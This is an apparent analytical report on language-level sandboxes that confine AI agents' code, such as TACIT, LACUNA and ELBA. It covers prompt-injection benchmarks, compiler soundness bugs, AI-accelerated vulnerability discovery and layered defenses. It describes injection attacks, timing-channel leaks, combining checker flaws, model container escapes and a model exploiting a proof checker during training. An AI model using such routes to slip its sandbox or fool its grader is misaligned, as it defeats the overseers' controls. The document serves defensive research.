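The types stopped every leak, but the two models leaked in only 13 of 262 trials without the wrapper. Claude resisted all 120 injections without the types, so its perfect score with them is hardly evidence that they work. The compiler errors that Odersky and colleagues include are more informative. In one, an agent tried to print an access key from inside `map`, and the compiler rejected the program for the same reason it would reject `save`.

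They also ran AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, workplace chat and travel, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. One attack in 1,926 succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another among the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counts any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues rightly don't consider this a hole in the type system, since the host's policy allowed public reviews to reach the user.

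### What zero leaks can support

Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of a leak, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. A common convention takes as the upper bound the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is about 2.3 percent for the 131 trials and about 24 percent for the 11 malicious requests alone. A true leak rate of 1 percent would be consistent with the results, and at that rate a company whose agents faced a thousand such attacks a day would leak about ten secrets daily.

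Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. The 120 injection trials reused the same 12 tasks and 10 injections, so they contain less information than 120 unrelated trials would.

Neither figure is a bound for an attacker who searches for compiler flaws. The formula estimates how often programs leak when these models write them in response to these prompts. An attacker can try thousands of unusual programs and keep the one that works. The compiler always gives the same result for the same program, so a program that it wrongly accepts will leak on every run.

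Odersky and colleagues describe no attack in which a model was asked to look for such a program. The attacks were attempts to persuade the model to leak, or they supplied it with code that read the secrets openly. A compiler with a serious flaw could have passed all 262 trials if no agent happened to trigger it. The trials are decent evidence that safe mode works against careless or manipulated agents, but the threat model also includes a model that fully cooperates with an attacker, and the experiment hardly tested that case.

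### The cost in task success and retries

On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala for TACIT than by calling tools in the usual way. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it. In the customer-service tests, 0.3 to 7.9 percent of the programs failed to compile at first, and the agent usually needed only one or two more attempts.

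In the trials with secrets, Claude completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup caused the gap, because Claude often ran out of time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. The wrapper therefore probably didn't make Claude more capable.

Results on AgentDojo were more mixed. The comparison there was with CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data at run time in its own interpreter for a subset of Python. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81 percent. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4 percent. Lower task completion also affects security, because hosts tend to loosen a sandbox that gets in the way, as most users of Java's Security Manager did.

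### LACUNA and the compiler as the only guard

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom had also worked on TACIT, took the idea further in *LACUNA*. In LACUNA, a programmer can leave a hole in a program and describe in plain words what should fill it. When the program reaches the hole, a model writes the missing code. The system inserts the code, runs the compiler again from inside the running program, and loads the result into the same process. The model's code can use the surrounding local variables, as if the programmer had written it there.

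The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from an account balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code does the subtraction correctly but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. An ordinary Python program would have changed the balance before anyone noticed the error.

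Zhao and colleagues add no safety checks of their own, writing that "the guarantee is the host compiler's soundness". They recommend safe mode as well, because without it a model's code could still use reflection or start an outside program.

About 400 tests of the checker all gave the expected result. Each test combined some host code with a piece of code that was either valid or wrong in a way common among agents, so the tests didn't cover deliberate attempts to find flaws. In AgentDojo, eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues connect these successes to a limit of their approach. If a task requires permission to send messages, the types don't stop an attacker who influences the model from misusing that permission.

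LACUNA also reduced task success more than TACIT did on the customer-service benchmark. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76 percent of 392 tasks, compared with 90 percent for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which understates the 14-point gap. The compiler rejected 89 percent of the programs that a weaker model wrote for one group of tasks.

### What researchers have proved about capture checking

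LACUNA's guarantee depends on the compiler being correct, but researchers' proofs have mostly been about calculi, which are tiny model languages that contain just the features of interest. *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) reports that a proof assistant had already checked the soundness of the first such calculus, and extends this work to a later version.

Xu, Bračevac and their coauthors then replaced the foundation with a new calculus. They write that earlier attempts to track capabilities stored inside lists and other data structures had "suffered from several soundness issues". For the new calculus, they proved progress and preservation in Lean, and also that a program can't use a capability outside the block it belongs to. Scala programmers use a more convenient notation, which the researchers translate into the calculus. They proved that this translation preserves types,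 but did not check that proof by computer.

Two papers from July 2026 go further. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) sorts capabilities into kinds and proves in Lean that the types correctly describe a program's effects. *System Capybara* (2026) proves that a newer calculus is memory-safe and free of data races, in which two threads interfere with the same data. Its calculi leave out classes, which almost every Scala program uses, as well as exceptions and several other features that the real compiler has to handle. The formal models that did not reveal the 2016 flaw had similar omissions.

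Nobody has yet proved that safe mode's intended guarantees hold. Odersky and colleagues say that a proof would need a further argument, which could follow other researchers' work on the boundary between safe and unsafe Rust.

### A soundness bug in the experimental checker

In the forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user reported that the compiler had accepted a function whose type omitted some of the capabilities it held. A Scala developer confirmed that this was a bug in the implementation. He added that the compiler would also have accepted the function as pure, which he called "even more wrong".

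This mistake would let code pass a function like `save` to `map`, and the Java runtime wouldn't catch it. The developers soon merged a fix, but the user still saw the problem in a later test version. A daily build from the end of December 2025 rejected his program.

The user found the bug by accident while writing ordinary code and apologized for running into so many unusual cases. That suggests a deliberate search would have found it quickly. The small number of public reports isn't very reassuring either, because few people have used the feature. Scala's developers describe capture checking in their documentation as "still highly experimental and unstable". When VirtusLab wrote about safe mode in spring 2026, it was available only in the compiler's daily test builds.

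### Leaks that a perfect checker would allow

Even a pure function can leak one bit of a secret through its running time, and TACIT is not designed to prevent this. An agent that repeated the process could in principle learn a 128-bit key in 128 steps, and the test for secret text in the agent's output would not detect it.

Outside programs are a more practical worry. A host can let an agent run certain commands, but Scala's types don't restrict what a command does once it starts, so the protection then depends on which commands the host allows. For sensitive uses, Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT inside an ordinary sandbox, and VirtusLab gives similar advice. A container would limit what an outside program can reach, and would also help if a compiler flaw let an agent's code escape.

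### Joe-E and Safe Haskell

Like safe mode, predecessors such as Joe-E, a subset of Java from 2010, and Hardened JavaScript let a program affect the outside world only through objects it has received. But Joe-E's types don't record which capabilities a function holds, so a Joe-E version of `map` could not easily distinguish `length` from `save`. According to Odersky and colleagues, such languages rely on run-time mechanisms alone and would need either capability tracking in the types or very restricted functions to guarantee purity.

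Haskell's types show whether a function is pure. Any operation that affects the outside world has a type marked IO, and so does any code that performs it. If a host asks an agent for a program of type Int, a program that deletes files before returning a number has the wrong type. A few Haskell functions remove the mark, so Haskell's developers created Safe Haskell, a version of the language that excludes those functions. Programmers select it with a compiler setting.

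In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) used Safe Haskell to build ELBA, a system similar to TACIT. They noticed the same problem that weakens the TACIT experiment: all four of their models resisted all 105 of the AgentDojo attacks they tried, even with the protections off. So they simulated the worst case by changing ELBA to give a model only the attacker's instructions whenever the text it was reading contained an attack.

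All 735 of these attacks on each model failed with the protections on, compared with a success rate of up to 42 percent for the most vulnerable model with them off. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate with protections on would be about 0.4 percent per model. The protections also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 523 to 351 out of 735.

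This is a better test than TACIT's because the model's own defenses no longer protect it. But the attacks still came from a fixed benchmark and weren't aimed at flaws in Haskell's compiler. Zhou and colleagues argue for testing defenses with attackers who adapt to them, and cite an automated attacker from OpenAI that consistently got past GPT-5.5's own defenses. Nobody has reported using such an attacker against the compiler behind ELBA or TACIT.

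### A restricted interpreter for Python

Most agents write Python, which doesn't have a type checker of this kind. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American bank Capital One that restricts the language in another way. STELP parses an agent's program and checks it against a list of permitted language features, which the host can adjust. If the program passes, STELP runs it one statement at a time and adds controls such as time limits on calls to outside tools.

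Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 dangerous ones, made by asking a model to add faults to the harmless ones. It blocked all 470 dangerous programs and allowed 98.1 percent of the harmless ones. It added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to a program's running time.

The dangerous programs contained 12 known kinds of fault, including endless loops and attempts to read a password file. The researchers had chosen STELP's settings for this evaluation. The test shows that the filter catches known faults, but a searcher would look for a dangerous program made entirely of permitted features. STELP's list of permitted features is a sounder starting point than the list of blocked operations that Stinner kept extending in pysandbox. But STELP passes approved code to the standard Python interpreter, so its trusted base includes the whole interpreter, as pysandbox's did.

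## What the cases share and what they say about the risk

In these seven cases, most of the flaws that mattered were in the software that applied a language's rules, or in functions and objects that the host left accessible to programs. Mistakes in the rules themselves did less harm. The table lists one well-documented flaw, or group of flaws, from each case. Type soundness has two rows because Java and Rust turned out differently.

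| Case | Where the flaw lay | Who found it | How long it had existed | How fast the fix came | Did another layer hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java sandbox, 61 exploits | Mostly ways around the checker: libraries and reflection | Security researchers, many at one company | Mostly unknown | Patches often left the cause in place | Rarely: 56 gave a complete bypass |
| Java and Scala, null flaw | Rules | Two researchers | 12 years | Java planned a fix, Scala put it off | Yes, run-time casts |
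| Rust, lifetime flaw | Implementation: compiler | A developer | Known since the first stable release | Partly open after 11 years | No |
| vm2, access to host prototypes | Way around: host objects | Not recorded | About three and a half years | Patched in 2026 | No |
| Wasmtime, Cranelift escape | Implementation: compiler | Its own developers, with AI | Eleven versions | Within the three-week search | Yes, the default Spectre protection |
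| Lean, Collatz flaw | Implementation: kernel | One person, with AI | Unknown | Same day | Only an up-to-date second checker |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Implementation: Lean's front end and DeepSeek's grader | Training found it, forum members noticed | Unknown | Newer versions of Lean already gave a warning | No |
| Scala capture checker | Implementation: compiler | A user, by accident | Unknown | A quick fix, then a further one | No |

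Five of the eight rows describe implementation mistakes. None of the eight describes a harm that the language never promised to prevent, such as a program leaking a secret through its running time, probably because people rarely file bug reports about such harms.

Another layer held in three rows, but in two of them its designers had built it for a different purpose. Java's casts were meant to catch old code, and Wasmtime's Spectre protection was meant to stop a different attack. A host can't count on a protection built for something else happening to work.

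### Seven Rocq bugs in 72 hours

The proof assistant Rocq gives the most dramatic figure for how much AI speeds up the search. People used to find about one soundness bug a year in it. In 2026 an AI-led search found seven in about 72 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate per calendar hour rose by a factor of

$$\frac{7/72}{1/8760} \approx 850$$

With only seven bugs, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 340 to 1,750. The choice of time window matters even more. If nobody found another bug for the rest of that year, the annual count would be only about seven times the old one.

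The factor of 850 is therefore not a forecast, because the comparison does not control for effort. Many agents can work during one calendar hour of an AI search, whereas nobody was looking for soundness bugs during most hours in earlier years. Experts also gave the models tips, so part of the credit belongs to people. Finally, a first serious search finds flaws that built up over many years, which a second search won't find again.

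Longer periods give a more useful figure. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, or 14 to 21 times as many. Wasmtime went from four advisories a year to 71 in eleven months, and vm2 from eight in a year to 45. Effort rose here too, with more than 100 people contributing code to the Firefox work, and vm2's increase may have had little to do with AI. Still, for a project's first year of serious AI search, five to twenty times as many reports seems a better guess than 850 times.

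### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, every fix leaves fewer for an attacker. In a workshop paper from 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether this effect was large enough to measure. He used a standard model from reliability engineering. If a release has $N$ flaws and people find each remaining one at rate $b$, then at time $t$ they discover new ones at the rate

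$$N b\, e^{-bt}$$

The rate falls as the supply runs down. If the supply is practically endless, it stays flat.

Rescorla looked for a fall in the rate of flaw discovery in four operating-system releases and found no significant trend in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, ignoring biases that exaggerated the decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years. His data were still consistent with no depletion at all.

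Two years later, Ozment and Schechter disagreed in *Milk or Wine*. They suspected that Rescorla's database often listed only recent versions as affected, which made old flaws look new. So they traced each reported flaw through the source code history of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

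A reliability model estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. Even in this favorable case, half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of the searchers' effort or skill, so reports could have fallen partly because people lost interest.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. They found that both had become more secure with time, although newer code was not necessarily safer. In spring 2026, Mozilla fixed a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old bug, both of which had been present throughout the years when Firefox appeared to be improving.

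The two findings are compatible if the number of flaws left to find depends on who is searching. People had probably found most of the flaws they could with their tools and time, and a better searcher could then find ones they had missed.

The recent history of curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices, supports this reading. On 24 August 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in it and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. The next day he had 29 reports from a third system, built by Aisle. Six became published vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. That is Aisle's own account, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, also credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group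 or person had found.

An empty result from one model is therefore weak evidence that a program is clean, as Wasmtime's October flaws also showed.

Mozilla's staff have been more hopeful. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This supports his view because it suggests that better models are working through a known supply of flaws instead of finding endless new kinds. But in May Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. By November, another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had identified 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

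It also isn't enough for the number of flaws to be finite if developers keep writing code. Suppose they introduce $a$ flaws a year and people find each remaining flaw at a yearly rate $b$. The number of hidden flaws then settles at $a/b$. With 20 new flaws a year and a rate of 0.25, there would be 80 hidden flaws. A search ten times as effective would reduce that to eight, but if AI also doubled the amount of new code, and the flaws with it, the number would settle at 16. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs to find only one of them to escape the sandbox.

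In principle, two independent searches can show how many flaws remain. Category Labs, a company that develops the Monad blockchain, describes the method, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two searches that find 40 and 30 flaws, with 10 in common, would suggest a total of 120. Category Labs warns that the searches may not be independent. If both models find the easy flaws, their results will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The searches also have to examine the same version of the program. The Firefox figures of 271 and 81 can't be used this way because Mozilla had fixed the first group before most of the second search took place.

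For language sandboxes, this favors small checkers that seldom change. A proof kernel of a few hundred lines might eventually have no flaws left to find, whereas almost every release of Wasmtime's compilers and Java's library has added new code to search for flaws.

### Who gains when both sides can search

Rescorla's doubts about depletion led him to ask whether reporting a flaw does any good. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against everyone who has not yet updated. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of those attacks, $C_{priv}$ the cost of secret attacks before publication, and $p$ the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

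$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks would cost 20 and public ones 100, $p$ has to exceed 83 percent. Rescorla thought $p$ was usually tiny, because two people searching a large program would seldom find the same flaw.

AI has probably raised $p$ a lot. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 reports at once. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that others would probably have found the same problems, because so many people now have capable models. The two Lean kernel flaws that surfaced within days of each other in July fit the same pattern. When others are likely to find a flaw soon, keeping it secret gives only brief protection.

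That strengthens the case for searching one's own sandbox for flaws, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this uncertain because both can use the same skills to find flaws. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) argues that defenders have the advantage if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

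*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes that condition more precise by treating flaws as a queue waiting for defenders. Its main result is that the expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that attackers' interest in a hidden flaw grows at rate $g$, that defenders find the flaw at rate $d$, and that they then patch it at rate $r$. On average, by the time the patch arrives, attackers' activity has grown by a factor of

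$$\frac{d}{d-g} \times \frac{r}{r-g}$$

as long as $g$ is smaller than both $d$ and $r$. If defenders take ten months on average to find a flaw and half a month to patch it, while activity grows at 5 percent a month, the factor is about 2. At 10 percent a month the average has no limit, however fast the patching, because the few flaws that stay hidden for years attract so many attacks. Finding flaws quickly is therefore as necessary as fixing them.

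At the moment, though, many projects have too few people to fix the flaws. Pesoli and Errico (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that models can rapidly increase the number of reports, but the number of volunteers who check them and release fixes for open-source software doesn't grow to match. Resilient Cyber's *the receipts are in* reports that only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed through Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving defenders early access to its models, had patches at the time. Even the well-staffed Firefox team now spends 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

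The Wasmtime and Lean projects have so far coped well, fixing flaws within hours or weeks. vm2 has one main author and a design that keeps producing similar flaws, so more searching for them may mainly help people trying to escape the sandbox.

### Between a public fix and its installation

An attacker can learn where a flaw was from its fix in public source code. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well a model could exploit this. They gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, only what was public when each of six Firefox versions came out in September and October 2026. It built a working attack on each version for about $1,000, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them in total.

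The $1,000 figure excludes most of the expense, since the Firefox work cost more than $100,000 including preparation. An attacker would also have to prepare, but only once. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough.

Services that run other people's code have one advantage over browser users. They control their own servers and can update them within a day, as Tuleap did, whereas the owner of a phone may be unable to update its chip at all.

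Secrecy before the release helps, and Wasmtime's developers kept to it in April. The curl project, by contrast, has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since 20 October, and it received more than 50 of them in under four weeks, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026. Public handling is reasonable for minor bugs but would be a poor choice for a sandbox escape, because a single report can be all that a confined program needs to escape.

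### The arithmetic of layers

Given all this, a host will want more than one barrier. Suppose that two checkers each wrongly accept a bad program with probability $q$. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept it with probability $q^2$. With $q$ at 1 percent, that is one bad program in 10,000. If the mistakes are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, the probability is

$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

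A correlation of only 0.1 between the two checkers' failures makes joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if they failed independently, or roughly one in 900. If the two checkers share the faulty code, the correlation for that flaw is 1 and the second checker adds no protection against it.

Lean's checkers were clearly not independent. Of three false proofs that the official kernel accepted in the summer of 2026, nanoda also accepted one, and lean4lean shared the flaw behind another. If nanoda independently failed on 1 percent of bad proofs, the chance of it accepting any of the three would be only about 3 percent. Three proofs chosen because they were interesting can't establish a rate, but they suggest that $q^2$ is far too optimistic.

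The calculation is further off when someone searches deliberately than when the checkers share code. Suppose that one program in a million gets past the first checker and, independently, one in a million gets past the second. A random program then has a one in a trillion chance of getting past both. But a searcher with copies of both checkers can attack them separately, using about a million attempts on each, and then combine the two tricks in one program. The search takes about two million attempts instead of a trillion.

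The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined two flaws in this way, one in each checker. GLM 5.3 similarly combined two flaws in Firefox. The flaw revealed by the public fix was not enough on its own against the latest versions, so the model also used a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla has since fixed the second flaw.

A second checker protects much better against training pressure than against a deliberate search. A model rewarded only when both checkers accept its work gains nothing from fooling one of them, so it has to find both tricks by chance in the same attempt. If the checkers' flaws are independent, the million attempts in the earlier accident calculation become a trillion, far more than a normal training run makes. The advantage disappears if the checkers share a flaw or if the grader gives partial credit for passing one of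 them.

Layers work best when they restrict a program in different ways. Mozilla says that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the code that handles a web page runs in its own confined process. A few years ago, researchers found several ways out of that process by altering shared prototypes, much as programs escaped from vm2. Mozilla froze the prototypes instead of fixing each report separately, and in 2026 it saw in its logs that AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Hardened JavaScript is built on the same idea, so the failure of these persistent attempts is good evidence for its design.

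But the models did get through a language-level barrier in the same browser. Firefox confines some third-party libraries inside its own process, and one of the published bugs was a gap in the checks on values passing from a library to trusted code. Outer containers can fail too. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. A container around a language sandbox is still worth having, because an attacker then needs flaws in two very different systems.

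### Proving the trusted base correct

Machine-checked proof can remove flaws instead of adding barriers in front of them. CompCert, the verified C compiler, is an encouraging precedent. For a language sandbox, the ideal theorem would say that

$$\text{if the checker accepts } p, \text{ the compiled code of } p \text{ uses only what the host gave it}$$

for every program $p$. Such a theorem would cover programs that nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing can do. It would have to include the whole trusted base, and for most languages that work used to be hopelessly expensive.

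AI is reducing the work that formal verification takes. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. By comparison, verifying seL4, a single operating-system kernel, had taken 20 person-years.

The properties are narrower than one may expect from the number 123. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That is valuable, but a sandbox needs a guarantee about every program an attacker might submit, including how it behaves after compilation. The ideal theorem still isn't available, but these results make it much more plausible that someone will prove it for a small system like WebAssembly.

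In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction the Monad blockchain accepts can pay its fee. They think an AI model could now do more than 95 percent of that proof. But the theorem was about a mathematical model of the system, and the C++ code had a bug that the mathematical model lacked, which crashed one machine on a test network. Cranelift's proof failed in a similar way when the compiler changed and the mathematical model of it did not.

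In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the C++ bug when it had only the code and a design document. It found the bug when it had a formal specification of the function and instructions to look for a counterexample. This suggests that a precise specification is useful even without a proof, and it takes much less time to write than a proof does. The company has an interest in promoting formal verification, and it concedes that it ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

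Someone also has to read the specification, because a model that writes both the theorem and the proof may prove something as weak as the Dafny specification that a constant zero satisfied. The proofs depend on a proof kernel, so a host should be as cautious with proofs from a model trained to get them accepted as with any other untrusted proof.

Verification is probably the best long-term remedy for the implementation mistakes that make up most of the table. It would help less with confused deputies like those in the Java library, because a proof can catch them only if someone first states, for each method, what untrusted code must not be able to do.

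### What public bug reports leave out

All these estimates are based on reported flaws, so the totals, like the Java and vm2 records, partly reflect where people looked. The seven cases are also not a random sample of language sandboxes. Most are known because something went wrong, and sandboxes that have held for ten years are seldom studied individually.

The rules for counting flaws can change the total by a factor of a hundred. For one Firefox release, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs found by its own staff into three entries in the public catalog. Mozilla adds that some browser makers create no entries at all for flaws they find themselves. Ozment and Schechter treated a bundle of related fixes as one flaw so that each data point would be independent, which was sensible for their statistics but makes their figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

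Other counts are too high. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. After nine days, Stenberg's project had confirmed five and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of its 271 bugs as high severity based on the kind of crash they caused, and it generally doesn't check whether an attacker could use them. That is prudent for deciding what to fix first, but the ratings are weak evidence of how many real attacks the bugs would have allowed.

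Most failed searches go unpublished. The empty results for curl became known only because its founder likes to write about his work, and companies that sell AI security tools have more reason to announce the flaws they find than the searches that find nothing. The published record therefore probably overstates how often a search succeeds. It also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

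Flaws that models find during training may be the worst documented. The flaw that DeepSeek's model found became public because the company published two of the false proofs along with the model. A company that notices its model cheating a checker can repair the grader, and nobody outside would know that the checker had a flaw.
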